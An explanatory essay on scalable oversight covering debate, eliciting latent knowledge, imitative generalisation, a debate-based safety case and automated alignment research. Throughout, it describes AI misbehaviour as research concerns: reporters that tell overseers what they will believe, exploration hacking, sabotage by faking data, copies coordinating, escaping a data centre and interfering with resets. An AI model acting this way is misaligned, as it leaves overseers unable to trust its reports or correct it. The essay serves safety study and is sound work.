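Suppose Alice is asked whether an odd number of switches in a row of 16 are on, and falsely says yes. Alice must then write down the running answer, odd or even, after each switch. This record must contain an error. If switch 11 is off but Alice's answer still changes from even to odd there, Bob names entry 11, which takes four bits because there are 16 entries. The judge then reads three more bits: Alice's answer before switch 11, the state of the switch, and Alice's answer after it. The judge has caught the lie by reading seven bits, without counting the switches.

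The saving grows with the size of the problem. With 1,048,576 switches, Bob needs 20 bits to name an entry, and the judge reads 23 in all. For a calculation of s simple steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide under the 2018 assumptions. For any such problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, the theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed advice for each question length.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge would need around 20 queries for a question a million bits long. They also proved that the judge can't do much better, because any problem in which every bit of the question can matter requires at least about log₂(n) queries, where n is the number of bits in the question.

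The result saves the judge time, but the debaters still have unlimited computing power in the proof, and Alice may have to write out a million entries so that the judge can read 23 bits. A query is also much simpler than what people usually mean by a judgement, since checking one entry about a switch takes a second and leaves no room for opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open problems, which are what effect adding questions about human values would have and whether debates between real language models would save the judge as much time.

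### What the human still has to get right

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example closer to real work. A researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice reads the studies and predicts what a human expert would say about each one. Bob disputes one prediction, and a person judges only that study. The person makes one judgement instead of hundreds, but it requires expertise, and two competent people might disagree about it.

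Besides answering that last question, the judge has several other duties in the versions of debate described so far:

- to keep the debaters to the disputed point, and rule against one who changes the subject;
- to decide whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the larger one;
- to rule against a debater caught in a misleading minor point, even if that debater's main point was more moving;
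- to accept "nobody can tell" as an answer only when a debater has shown why.

A judge can sometimes check an argument without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to a few lines about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms from an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. But one debater, Alice, denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that Alice must be wrong. This gives some hope for the concept gap, at least where a person can check the form of the argument. Irving and colleagues still expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and left open whether people are good at checking statements whose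 words they do not understand.

The theory takes the judge's answers to the small questions as given. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any question. Under this model, the correct result of the caffeine review is the one that follows from what the human would say about every study. A proof that debate works shows that a few human judgements can stand in for many. If the human would accept a certain kind of bad study, a perfect debate will reproduce the mistake.

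Judges' occasional mistakes do less harm than consistent ones because a majority vote can correct them. If three judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't correct a misconception that all three share, and a debater trained to win has an incentive to steer the argument towards it, a problem known as judge hacking.

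The plan to use a reward model in place of the human judge assumes that judging is easier than debating. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if the judge model needed human-level ability before anyone could train the debaters, developers would first have to align the judge, which is the problem debate was meant to solve. He considered this unresolved.

### Winning and reporting what one knows

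Debate rewards Alice according to the judge's verdict, so the reward favours reporting what she knows only if the judge can also recognise the truth once Bob has made the best case for it. Irving conceded in the same interview that "maybe winning the game is not exactly aligned".

The vault from the ELK report shows how debate can fail. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the diamond is a fake, but the judge trusts the camera and no argument will change that, so a debater that says "fake" loses. Since each is free to choose its answer, both learn to say that the diamond is safe, and the judge hears no disagreement. Bob knows everything that Alice knows but gains nothing by revealing it. If the judge could weigh the stone, Bob could win by predicting the reading on the scale.

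*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes the same point with a mathematical model. Each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1 and may reveal only true facts about the world. The judge updates correctly on each fact but can take in only a limited number. A debater loses more reward the further its own answer is from the judge's final belief, and gains more the further its opponent's answer is from that belief. Each debater therefore does best by predicting what the judge will end up believing and giving that as its answer.

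Suppose the question is whether all ten cables of a bridge are sound. They are, but the judge starts by giving each cable an even chance of being sound. If the honest debater has time to show only three, the other debater can fill its turns with irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the chance that the other seven are all sound at 1 in 128, which is less than 1 per cent confidence in a true claim, and the answer that earns the most reward is 1/128.

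This model leaves out one of debate's main strengths, as Kovařík and Carey acknowledge. In the full protocol, Alice could claim that all ten cables are sound and challenge Bob to name a bad one. Bob couldn't, so Alice would win after a single exchange. But the model does show that debate can fail even when the debaters are well informed, the judge reasons correctly and every statement is true. The rules must also let the honest side make a broad claim and require the opponent to find a fault in it.

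Kovařík and Carey also suggest a practical check: run the debate again with the speakers in the opposite order. If the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This check would miss the vault case, where the judge believes the camera regardless of who speaks last.

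## The case that human judgement sets the limit

Stronger debaters would not help a judge who trusts the vault's camera, because both debaters already know the diamond is a fake. In 2020 Paul Christiano, who had helped invent both amplification and debate, described a class of knowledge that this kind of training might never bring out. He thought neither method alone was likely to keep up with increasingly capable systems.

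### Inaccessible information

A company could train a model to predict what a customer, Alice, will say next, and check each prediction by waiting to hear what she says. A model that predicts well may have built up a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a statement about her thoughts in the same way.

Christiano called information accessible if people can get it in one of two ways, and inaccessible otherwise. The first is checking, in which people test a claim using other things they can find out, even if they can run only one such test in all of training. The second is transfer, in which the simplest model that answers the checkable questions also gives right answers to questions that people can't check. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow's river levels by simulating rainfall and drainage might also predict next year's if the simulation ran for longer.

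Christiano thought even this kind of transfer was doubtful. He had less hope for Alice's thoughts, since a model can predict her words without having any part that puts her thoughts into sentences. Training would have to add that part, and would need some way to tell a true description from a plausible one. The same difficulty turns up in many ordinary settings:

| People can check | They would like to know |
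|---|---|
| What a bank statement shows | How much money they really have |
| What appears on a computer's screen | Whether an intruder controls the computer |
| Whether a machine breaks down tomorrow | Whether one of its parts has hidden damage |
| Whether an argument convinces them | Whether the argument is correct |

The company could train its model to say plausible and consistent things about Alice's thoughts, and mark it down for anything that sounds wrong. Christiano's main worry was that the model would then learn to answer a different question. Asked whether Alice is happy with her contract, it would predict which answer its trainers would rate most highly, and give that. This substitute question is always accessible, because the ratings show whether the model got it right. A weak model would do this badly because it would misjudge what people find believable, but a model that understood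 its trainers well would score at least as high as an honest one. On questions that people can check carefully, they rate the true answer most highly, so the two models would behave identically.

Amplification and debate don't remove the problem. If the person and the copies in an amplification tree never work out what Alice is thinking, the model is never trained on an answer that contains it. If a judge can't tell a true account of her thoughts from a merely believable one, the debaters learn to give the believable one. Christiano still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available, because it could make up for a model's advantages in speed, size and experience. He described his argument for this limit as informal and saw a reasonable chance that someone would use one of its gaps to find a solution.

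Christiano doubted that developers could manage without inaccessible information. He imagined a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured figures. It would let its software decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither loss would show up in the figures. People who judged an AI system's plans only by what they could check might similarly lose out to rivals whose systems used everything they knew.

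### The direct translator and the human simulator

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues stated the problem more precisely. They add a reporter to the vault's predictor, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what has happened, because nobody can reliably answer questions about the most complicated plans. At first sight they found it plausible that such a reporter would also answer hard questions honestly, because the predictor already understands the situation.

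To see how this could go wrong, they imagined that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of facts with arrows to show which facts depend on which, and with probabilities attached. Given a video, one can work backwards through the diagram to the facts that probably produced it. The human's diagram might have an entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's diagram might have no such entry and instead record what is at each point in space.

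Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and converts its position into the human's terms. The human simulator uses only the forecast video and the planned actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. If a plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

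Training may not favour the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong, each time because a mirror in the vault fooled them. The direct translator always gives the true answer, so it disagrees with those 100 labels, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and disagrees with none. Training reduces disagreement with the labels, so it favours the human simulator. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match every label, and the labels give no reason to prefer either.

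The simulator gains from the mistakes only if they are predictable. If the 100 wrong labels came from people pressing the wrong button at random, neither reporter could predict them and both would lose on all 100. But people usually misread a scene for a reason, and a good predictor of people can learn that reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected errors in human labels to cause serious trouble once AI became sufficiently powerful. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful. People could label only the cases they felt sure of, and another AI could point out possible mistakes. Researchers could also recheck or discard the few labels that had an unusually large effect on the reporter. If something else in the training favoured the direct translator, a few errors would do no harm. Christiano and colleagues regarded the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator as the more basic problem,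 because even perfect labels would not break it.

### Improving the overseer's judgement

To find training cases that would separate the two reporters, they next played both sides of a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that method would produce a bad one.

The builder begins by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, but the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the trick.

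The breaker replies with a better simulator that imitates a person patient enough to check all 100 weaknesses. It finds weakness 9 and matches the operator's label. It fails only when an AI attacks the camera through a weakness nobody has listed, such as the transistor fault that depends on unknown physics. No such case appears in training, because no human operator could devise one on purpose.

In this exchange, the operator's labels supply the information the observer lacked, and the patient simulator makes up for the observer's lack of time. Of the three gaps between overseer and model, only the gap in concepts remains, because the transistor attack depends on ideas that no amount of checking by a person would reveal.

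AI assistants could help people to run experiments, test hypotheses and learn new physics, so that the operator could plan attacks that no unaided person would think of. Carelessly trained assistants might mislead people, and amplification and debate are meant to prevent this. Christiano and colleagues assume that the methods succeed, so the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as they can, given their abilities, time and resources. The breaker accepts all of this but objects that the assistance may require too many resources.

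Training can improve a network through changes that nobody understands, while science advances by steps that people can follow, so there is no obvious reason why both should yield the same discoveries for the same effort. The predictor might cost 10 million dollars to train and learn the physics of the transistor fault in the process, while assistants able to discover that physics and teach it to people would cost 100 million. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds little to the predictor's cost, say 1 million. Assistants built for that sum might teach people something new about cameras, but not the fact on which the attack depends. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would again match every label in training and miss the attack.

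The breaker can accept that a tree of people thinks for longer than one person, and that an honest debater can expose a lie, but still questions whether either process will find what training finds with a similar amount of compute. In his work on ascription universality, Christiano had hoped that an overseer only slightly more powerful than a model could be as well informed as the model, but the counterexample describes a world in which that hope fails.

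### Imitative generalisation

If training is the more efficient way to discover things, people might use it to improve their own understanding, which is the idea behind imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* starts from the premise that overseers need access to everything their models know, because otherwise a model could propose plans that look good to them but have serious consequences they can't foresee. Training a model to answer questions won't provide this access, because people can train it only on questions they can answer. In imitative generalisation, a program instead searches for notes that would help a person make good predictions, and people use the best notes to answer new questions.

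For example, a fruit wholesaler might want to use photographs of past crates of pears to predict which crates will spoil within a week. An ordinary network might learn that pears on green trays spoil, because one warehouse used green trays and had a faulty refrigerator. It would then reject sound pears on green trays from other warehouses. In imitative generalisation, the program would compare notes such as "pears on green trays spoil" and "pears with a brown ring round the stem spoil". It would score each note by how well a person predicts spoilage with it and how plausible that person finds it.

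Suppose there are 20 past crates. A person using the tray note gives a probability of 0.9 to what happened to each crate, and a person using the stem note gives 0.8. The tray note fits the record about ten times better, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12 and 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012. But if the person found the stem note 100 times more plausible before seeing the record, the stem note still scores higher overall. People can read and understand the stem note, and apply it to pears from any warehouse.

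In the vault example, the notes would change a person's whole picture of the world, and people would need AI assistants to help read and use them. If the search took about as much compute as training the predictor, people would no longer fall behind the predictor. An operator with the improved picture could plan an attack on the transistors and label the resulting video correctly.

The breaker now supposes that the best notes don't mention diamonds or robbers. They might describe the world in terms that forecast the video very well but have no clear connection to anything people have words for. In the pear example, with 200 crates instead of 20, the tray note would fit about 17 billion times better than the stem note, which would far outweigh a hundredfold preference for the stem note. A large body of data can likewise favour notes that people find bizarre or can't interpret. Someone following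 those notes could forecast every frame without knowing whether the diamond was in the vault, so they couldn't label the cases for training an honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues thought people could still make progress in this position. They compared it to a case in which aliens simulate our universe and give us the program that runs it. Without the program, people might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the universe's laws. With it, they could watch the program run and look for the parts that correspond to rooms and people, which could take as little as a few years. The right match might be obvious once they found it. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognise the right match for any program they might receive, and they did not have one.

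They thought a neat mismatch, such as a model that represents atoms where people think of solid objects, was useful for examples but not very likely, and they worried more about messy mismatches. Large language models do some of their processing through structures that researchers can recognise, and much of it through structures that researchers could not recognise, at least in 2021. Some of that processing may have no short explanation.

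### Choosing between reporters that score equally well

Better labels had not solved the problem, so the builder turned to properties other than accuracy. One option was to reward a reporter for being simple. Suppose that describing how people reason takes a million numbers. If the predictor represents the world roughly as people do, a direct translator might need only 200,000, and a penalty on size would favour it. If the predictor works with atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond or a robber, and might need five million. The penalty would then favour the human simulator, which stays the same size however complex the predictor becomes because it only has to describe people.

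Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time was more promising. The human simulator has to work out from scratch what a person would infer from the video, while the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The direct translator might keep this advantage as models grow if the training cases were hard enough to slow the simulator down. They could not show how to guarantee such cases, and left open whether the idea would work.

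They also considered rewarding a reporter for relying on early stages of the predictor's calculation, reasoning that a theft comes before the picture that conceals it. But a competent robber might take control of the camera first and steal the diamond afterwards. From then on, nobody watching will notice anything, whether or not the diamond is stolen. A reporter that takes the quickest route to an acceptable answer can then report the diamond safe before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it.

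Another check compares a reporter's answers across cases. Two plans might be almost identical, except that a viewer could spot the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case shows itself to be a human simulator. The breaker replies that training would then favour a reporter whose false answers are consistent wherever people can compare them. Christiano and colleagues called the breaker's argument far from conclusive, since keeping false answers consistent might take more computation than answering truthfully.

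In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but its *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to every main family of proposals. In one winning idea, from Sam Marks, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The robber raises it faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video and no viewer could notice. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The training program could penalise such sudden flips. This would fail if the predictor stored its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

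Other entrants suggested training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful overseers, in the hope that it would extrapolate to truthful answers. The organisers replied that the reporter might learn to imitate an overseer somewhat better than any it had seen, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. The objection also applies to iterated amplification, which relies on a similar series of improving overseers.

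### Knowledge with no short justification

Sometimes people would understand a model's conclusion, but the model has no brief argument for it. An experienced violin dealer may see at once that an instrument is a forgery. Asked why, the dealer might mention the varnish or the curve of the scroll, but the judgement comes from having handled thousands of violins. Christiano found this sort of intuition more worrying than scientific theories, which are usually simple enough to state.

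In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that debaters may not be able to argue briefly from knowledge of very complex patterns or knowledge drawn from many examples. They mention expert intuition, knowledge of a language, and know-how in specialised tasks. In their own experiment, people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read, and supported their claims with brief quotations. A few passages could settle these questions, and the average debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story, or fewer than 1,000 of its roughly 28,000 characters.

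In a debate over whether a violin is a forgery, Alice and Bob might be two copies of a model that has learned from 20,000 violins. Alice says the violin is a forgery and Bob says it is genuine. Alice may be right, but showing the judge five of the violins she learned from would prove little, and the judge can't study all 20,000. The judge also can't decide by their past success, because Bob is a copy of Alice and has the same record. Without a debate, a good record would be some reason to trust the model about violins that nobody can test. That trust assumes the model answers untestable questions as honestly as testable ones, which is the kind of transfer that Christiano doubted.

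Amplification has a similar problem. The dealer's judgement draws on thousands of slight resemblances at once, so it may not split into questions that separate copies could answer.

Michael and colleagues hoped that a judge who could not understand the arguments would at least stay uncertain and so avoid the worst outcome, which is being misled. But an undecided judge gives a debater no more credit for a sound intuition than for an unsound one, so training would not elicit the sound intuition. Judges would also need to know when they are unsure, and those in the experiment were overconfident in the answers they felt most certain of.

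Shah and colleagues want a system's answers to receive feedback as good as that of a person who understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Most methods try to achieve this by having AI systems explain themselves, but some reasons may be hard to explain because they come from statistical patterns in a large body of data or from concepts that have no short description. Shah and colleagues hold that oversight should still take these reasons into account, but they leave open how it could.

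They also cite the ELK report's suggestion that better human judgement may not be enough, and list several alternatives, including attempts to find what a network knows without using human answers. They still chose to concentrate on debate because they had more hope of improving the overseer's judgement than of understanding and controlling what a model would learn from judgement that remained flawed.

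### How far the argument goes

Christiano and colleagues set an unusually demanding test, rejecting a method if they could describe a single coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They feared that a method suited to systems of human ability might break down soon after systems surpass that ability, with little warning and too little time to develop another. This is a good reason to search for such cases, but finding one doesn't show how often a real model would behave like the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that AI systems would work largely with familiar concepts, in which case the worst mismatches might never arise. They also acknowledged the view that people need only oversee weaker systems, which could then help to solve the problem for stronger ones.

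The argument about science depends heavily on the limit on cost. In the invented example, people who could spend 100 million dollars on assistants would learn the physics behind the transistor attack, and their labels would then separate the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues impose the limit because they expect competition to tempt someone into using the cheaper and more dangerous system. How soon human judgement falls short therefore depends partly on how much developers will pay for oversight, or how much governments make them pay. More money would not obviously fix imitative generalisation, where the problem is interpreting the notes, though a few more years might.

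The claim that people would fall behind is unproved. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote to the ELK report that someone might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that training can find, which would undermine their counterexample. In its discussion of the prize entries, the Alignment Research Center explains that its human simulator stands for people with the best AI help that repeated rounds of training could provide. It allows that such a simulator might answer every question correctly. The simulator would then always agree with the direct translator, so it wouldn't matter which of them training produced. Believers in amplification and debate need something close to this to be true, but they haven't proved it either.

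Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. If they had to oversee a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. They would also push amplification and debate as far as possible, which they thought might catch many bad reporters, especially on cases chosen to be tricky. They thought these measures could plausibly work for models that only make predictions, but would almost certainly break down for large models that had learned to search for plans of their own.

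## The case that these methods need to work only for a time

Amplification and debate may need to work only until AI systems can help to replace them, rather than for every future AI system. The ELK report acknowledges this more modest hope. In that case, human judgement would still have a limit, but researchers would have a better method by the time AI systems passed it.

### Handing the problem on

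*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes and criticises one version of this plan. Developers first become confident that an AI system is not scheming, that is, covertly pursuing an aim of its own. Copies of the system then work with people on how to train and test a slightly more capable successor. If the evidence about the successor is good enough, it joins the research on the next system, and people gradually leave more of the work to AI. The developers hope that each system can do the research needed to make the next one safe, provided the next one is only a little more capable.

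The plan resembles iterated amplification, except that the copies do research instead of helping a person judge answers. Amplification uses the same method in every cycle, but these copies might replace amplification or debate with a method that depends less on human judgement.

The overseer's task is easier if these methods need to work only for a time. The ELK report's hardest case involves a system that exploits physics nobody understands. A system that does research about as well as a good human scientist may still work mostly with ideas that scientists can follow. If so, the gaps in information and computation matter more than the gap in concepts. This is likely but not certain, since a system's abilities can be uneven. AlphaFold understood proteins better than any person but was useless at most other things.

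The plan also has to succeed repeatedly. If each handover independently had a 95 per cent chance of going well, ten would all go well only about 60 per cent of the time. The odds might improve at later handovers because later systems should be better researchers, or worsen because people can check less of what those systems do.

### A safety case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what developers would have to show before relying on such a system. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A safety case is the developers' argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

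The imagined system is a slightly superhuman research agent that an AI company uses internally. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send this second copy a research question, and in perhaps 12 hours it does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They ask only about AI research and avoid questions that depend on values. The sketch focuses on the copy in the data centre and the danger that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

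The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the model.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues call such a model honest, but they define honesty as giving correct answers, whether or not the model knows they are correct.

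The first claim requires training to reach a point where neither debater could expect more reward by playing differently. The evidence would include a proof that models with realistic computing power can play this well, and signs that further training brings little improvement. But training might also level off because a model is holding back, which is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it, so that training never reinforces it. To test whether Alice is holding back, developers could stop training Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Alice was probably playing at full strength. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests of this kind, but they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

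Researchers can't test the second claim directly because they don't have the right answers to compare with the model's. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with a hypothetical process, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each branch. M would take far too much computation to run, so they need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and reasons to think that M's answers are mostly true. The proof might fail because of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split into so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the faulty one. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids them.

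M could also be wrong. Some truths, like the violin dealer's judgement and perhaps a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may have no step-by-step argument in their favour. A debater could use a word in different senses in different branches, and judges who each saw only one branch would not notice. The judges might also share a bias, which training would not average out. Researchers could use trial debates in mathematics to measure how often judges go wrong, though people who judge well there may judge badly where nobody can check the answer. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

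To support the third claim, the company would use debates to assess the model's every answer and action, and would retrain the model at regular intervals while using it. A version of the model trained for the purpose would also debate the truth of the finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. Suppose a false paper has a one in ten chance of passing each debate. If the debates were independent, only one false paper in 1,000 would pass three. But a paper that exploits a belief all the judges share could pass three debates as easily as one.

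### How much error the case allows

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as a malicious system could make it. They then compare the number of errors an agent can make with the number it needs for sabotage. Suppose that a 12-hour run involves 1,000 actions, that the error rate is 1 per cent, and that sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent can expect about ten bad actions, too few even if it chooses the best moment for each. But three separate runs would together produce about 30, enough for sabotage if the agents could coordinate. The resets are meant to prevent this coordination, but Buhl and colleagues note that a system might interfere with them, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

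They also estimate the loss over a longer period. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between one retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. If the training signal were perfect, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system would grow no faster than ρk√T. If debate training leaves the model wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, this adds a second loss proportional to ρε′T. When the number of decisions rises from 10,000 to a million, the bound on the first loss grows tenfold and the second loss grows a hundredfold. The loss per decision from the model's failure to keep up with new situations therefore shrinks over time, while the loss per decision from errors that the training signal can't correct stays the same.

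None of this helps if one decision can be disastrous. A single false report that a new AI system was safe could do enormous damage if people acted on it, so much of the safety depends on the extra check on finished papers. Buhl and colleagues accept that the fourth claim probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They see the sketch as a possible basis for using earlier systems, under careful conditions, to do the research that later ones will require. They judged the argument "not strong" with the techniques of 2025.

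*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) more broadly criticises AI alignment researchers for using safety cases mostly to justify existing systems. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to many other safety cases, because the sketch specifies how developers should train the system. But the sketch works through only one of the three threats it identifies. The other two, malicious code hidden in the agent's output and the agent's escape from the data centre, would need separate arguments.

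### What Yudkowsky, Irving and Christiano expect

gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a 90-minute debate on these questions between Yudkowsky and Irving at ILIAD III, a research conference, in August 2026. They first took turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, each raising a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky expected the alignment of superintelligent AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Much of the remaining discussion was about scalable oversight.

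If Yudkowsky is right about the institutions, having AI do the research might not rescue them, because they would still have to recognise a good solution when AI produced one. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about amplification in 2018, arguing that people can apply their good intentions only to what they understand. Irving's position requires institutions to be more capable than Yudkowsky thinks, but it doesn't require much confidence in the current timetable. When 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, asked when AI development should slow down, Irving answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right moment in the past. In the same interview, Irving said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all relying on some version of character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. In that combination, human-judged oversight doesn't have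 to catch everything by itself.

Christiano gave a bleaker estimate in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By then Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself. Patel (2026) summarises his view in *Paul Christiano*. Better graders, the people or systems that score a model's work in training, should help for the next few generations of models. So should fixing reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn reward without doing the task. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

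Christiano's forecasts put the bootstrapping argument on a very short schedule. He estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking power from humanity in that year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. On the faster path, the few generations of AI that better graders should help with might all arrive within months. He also doubted that risk assessment was mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong.

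### Whether people can judge the research

In 2026 Buhl, Pfau and Irving, who had helped write the debate sketch, joined Aleksandr Bowkis in setting out the main objection to plans of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the research could mislead everyone even if none of the AI systems involved were scheming.

The research has to produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe to use. Some of the work behind that estimate is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Other parts have no clear standard of success, and people make consistent mistakes in judging them. For example, researchers can score a model on a test of honesty, but they then have to decide what the score implies about a model that may know it is being tested.

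Scientists in other fields also make poor judgements, but later experiments tend to expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon this belief. In AI safety, however, developers might discover that a safety estimate was too optimistic only after they had released a dangerous system, when it could be too late to correct the mistake.

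Errors could be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI also makes mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may also have to hurry because there is so much to read. Eventually the arguments may rely on concepts that people don't have.

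Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers initially think a new system is as likely to be scheming as not. They then receive ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is in doubt, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33 per cent.

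Debate is poorly suited to catching this kind of error, because it works by leading the judge to one faulty step, and here every step may be sound. An opponent could still win by pointing out that all ten papers share an assumption, if it knew this. Other connections are harder to spot, because a group of papers can depend on one another as a whole even if no two of them appear related. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concludes that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to combine evidence of this sort.

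Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 research on human feedback, gave one of the standard replies in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, which is that checking work is often easier than producing it. A digital signature is an extreme case, since anyone can verify it but it is very hard to forge without the secret key. Leike argued that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to check than to produce. This is plausible for proofs and code, but an overall safety estimate could be easier to check than to write and still be too hard to check reliably.

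Buhl and colleagues offered a narrower defence in their sketch. Judges of AI research should have fewer moral and emotional biases than judges of most subjects, though they will still make reasoning errors. The rules of debate could also let a debater block questions that people tend to get wrong. This would help with known weaknesses in human judgement, but Bowkis worries mostly about errors that nobody has noticed.

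Another proposal is to reduce how much people have to judge. An AI system would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a second system would try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. More accurate predictions would give the new papers a higher score. People could then read these few papers closely. But if the original research shared a mistake, faithful summaries would probably repeat it.

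Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, calls the handover "a very good plan" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but thinks people still have to work on the hardest problems themselves. Alignment research may still need a lot of human labour when those problems arrive. Making the AI researcher trustworthy might require solving some of them first, and a race between developers could leave too little time to do everything at the end. Hubinger also argues that people who have never worked on a problem don't know what to ask an AI researcher to do, and can't tell how well it is doing. Human judgement of alignment research may therefore improve with practice, but only if people keep doing it.

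Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), accepts that the plan to automate this research could fail in many ways. He still thinks developers should try extremely hard to make it work, because it would be unwise to count on any of the alternatives. He adds that the plan needs money, staff, computing power and time, and that getting enough time will require restraint in building more capable systems. This is a good argument for attempting the plan, but it gives no reason to believe a reassuring result from it.

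### Signs that the time is running out

In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of their work. Some records were so long that help from another model was useful, but nothing in them was fundamentally beyond human understanding. It would be a bad sign if careful reviewers with plenty of time could no longer tell whether a piece of work was sound, because the difficulty would then lie in the ideas rather than the amount of material.

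Bowkis, Buhl and their co-authors suggest experiments that could show whether oversight is keeping up with AI systems. Non-experts could use debate or another method to judge work that experts can already judge reliably, and researchers could compare their verdicts with the experts'. AI systems could attempt research problems that scientists solved after the systems' training data ended. One team could also have an AI system hide errors in papers while a second team, with AI help, tried to find them. If the second team found a smaller share of the errors with each new generation of models, the period in which human-judged oversight works would be nearing its end. These experiments need someone who knows the right answer, so they can give warning only while experts are still ahead of AI systems on some of the relevant work.

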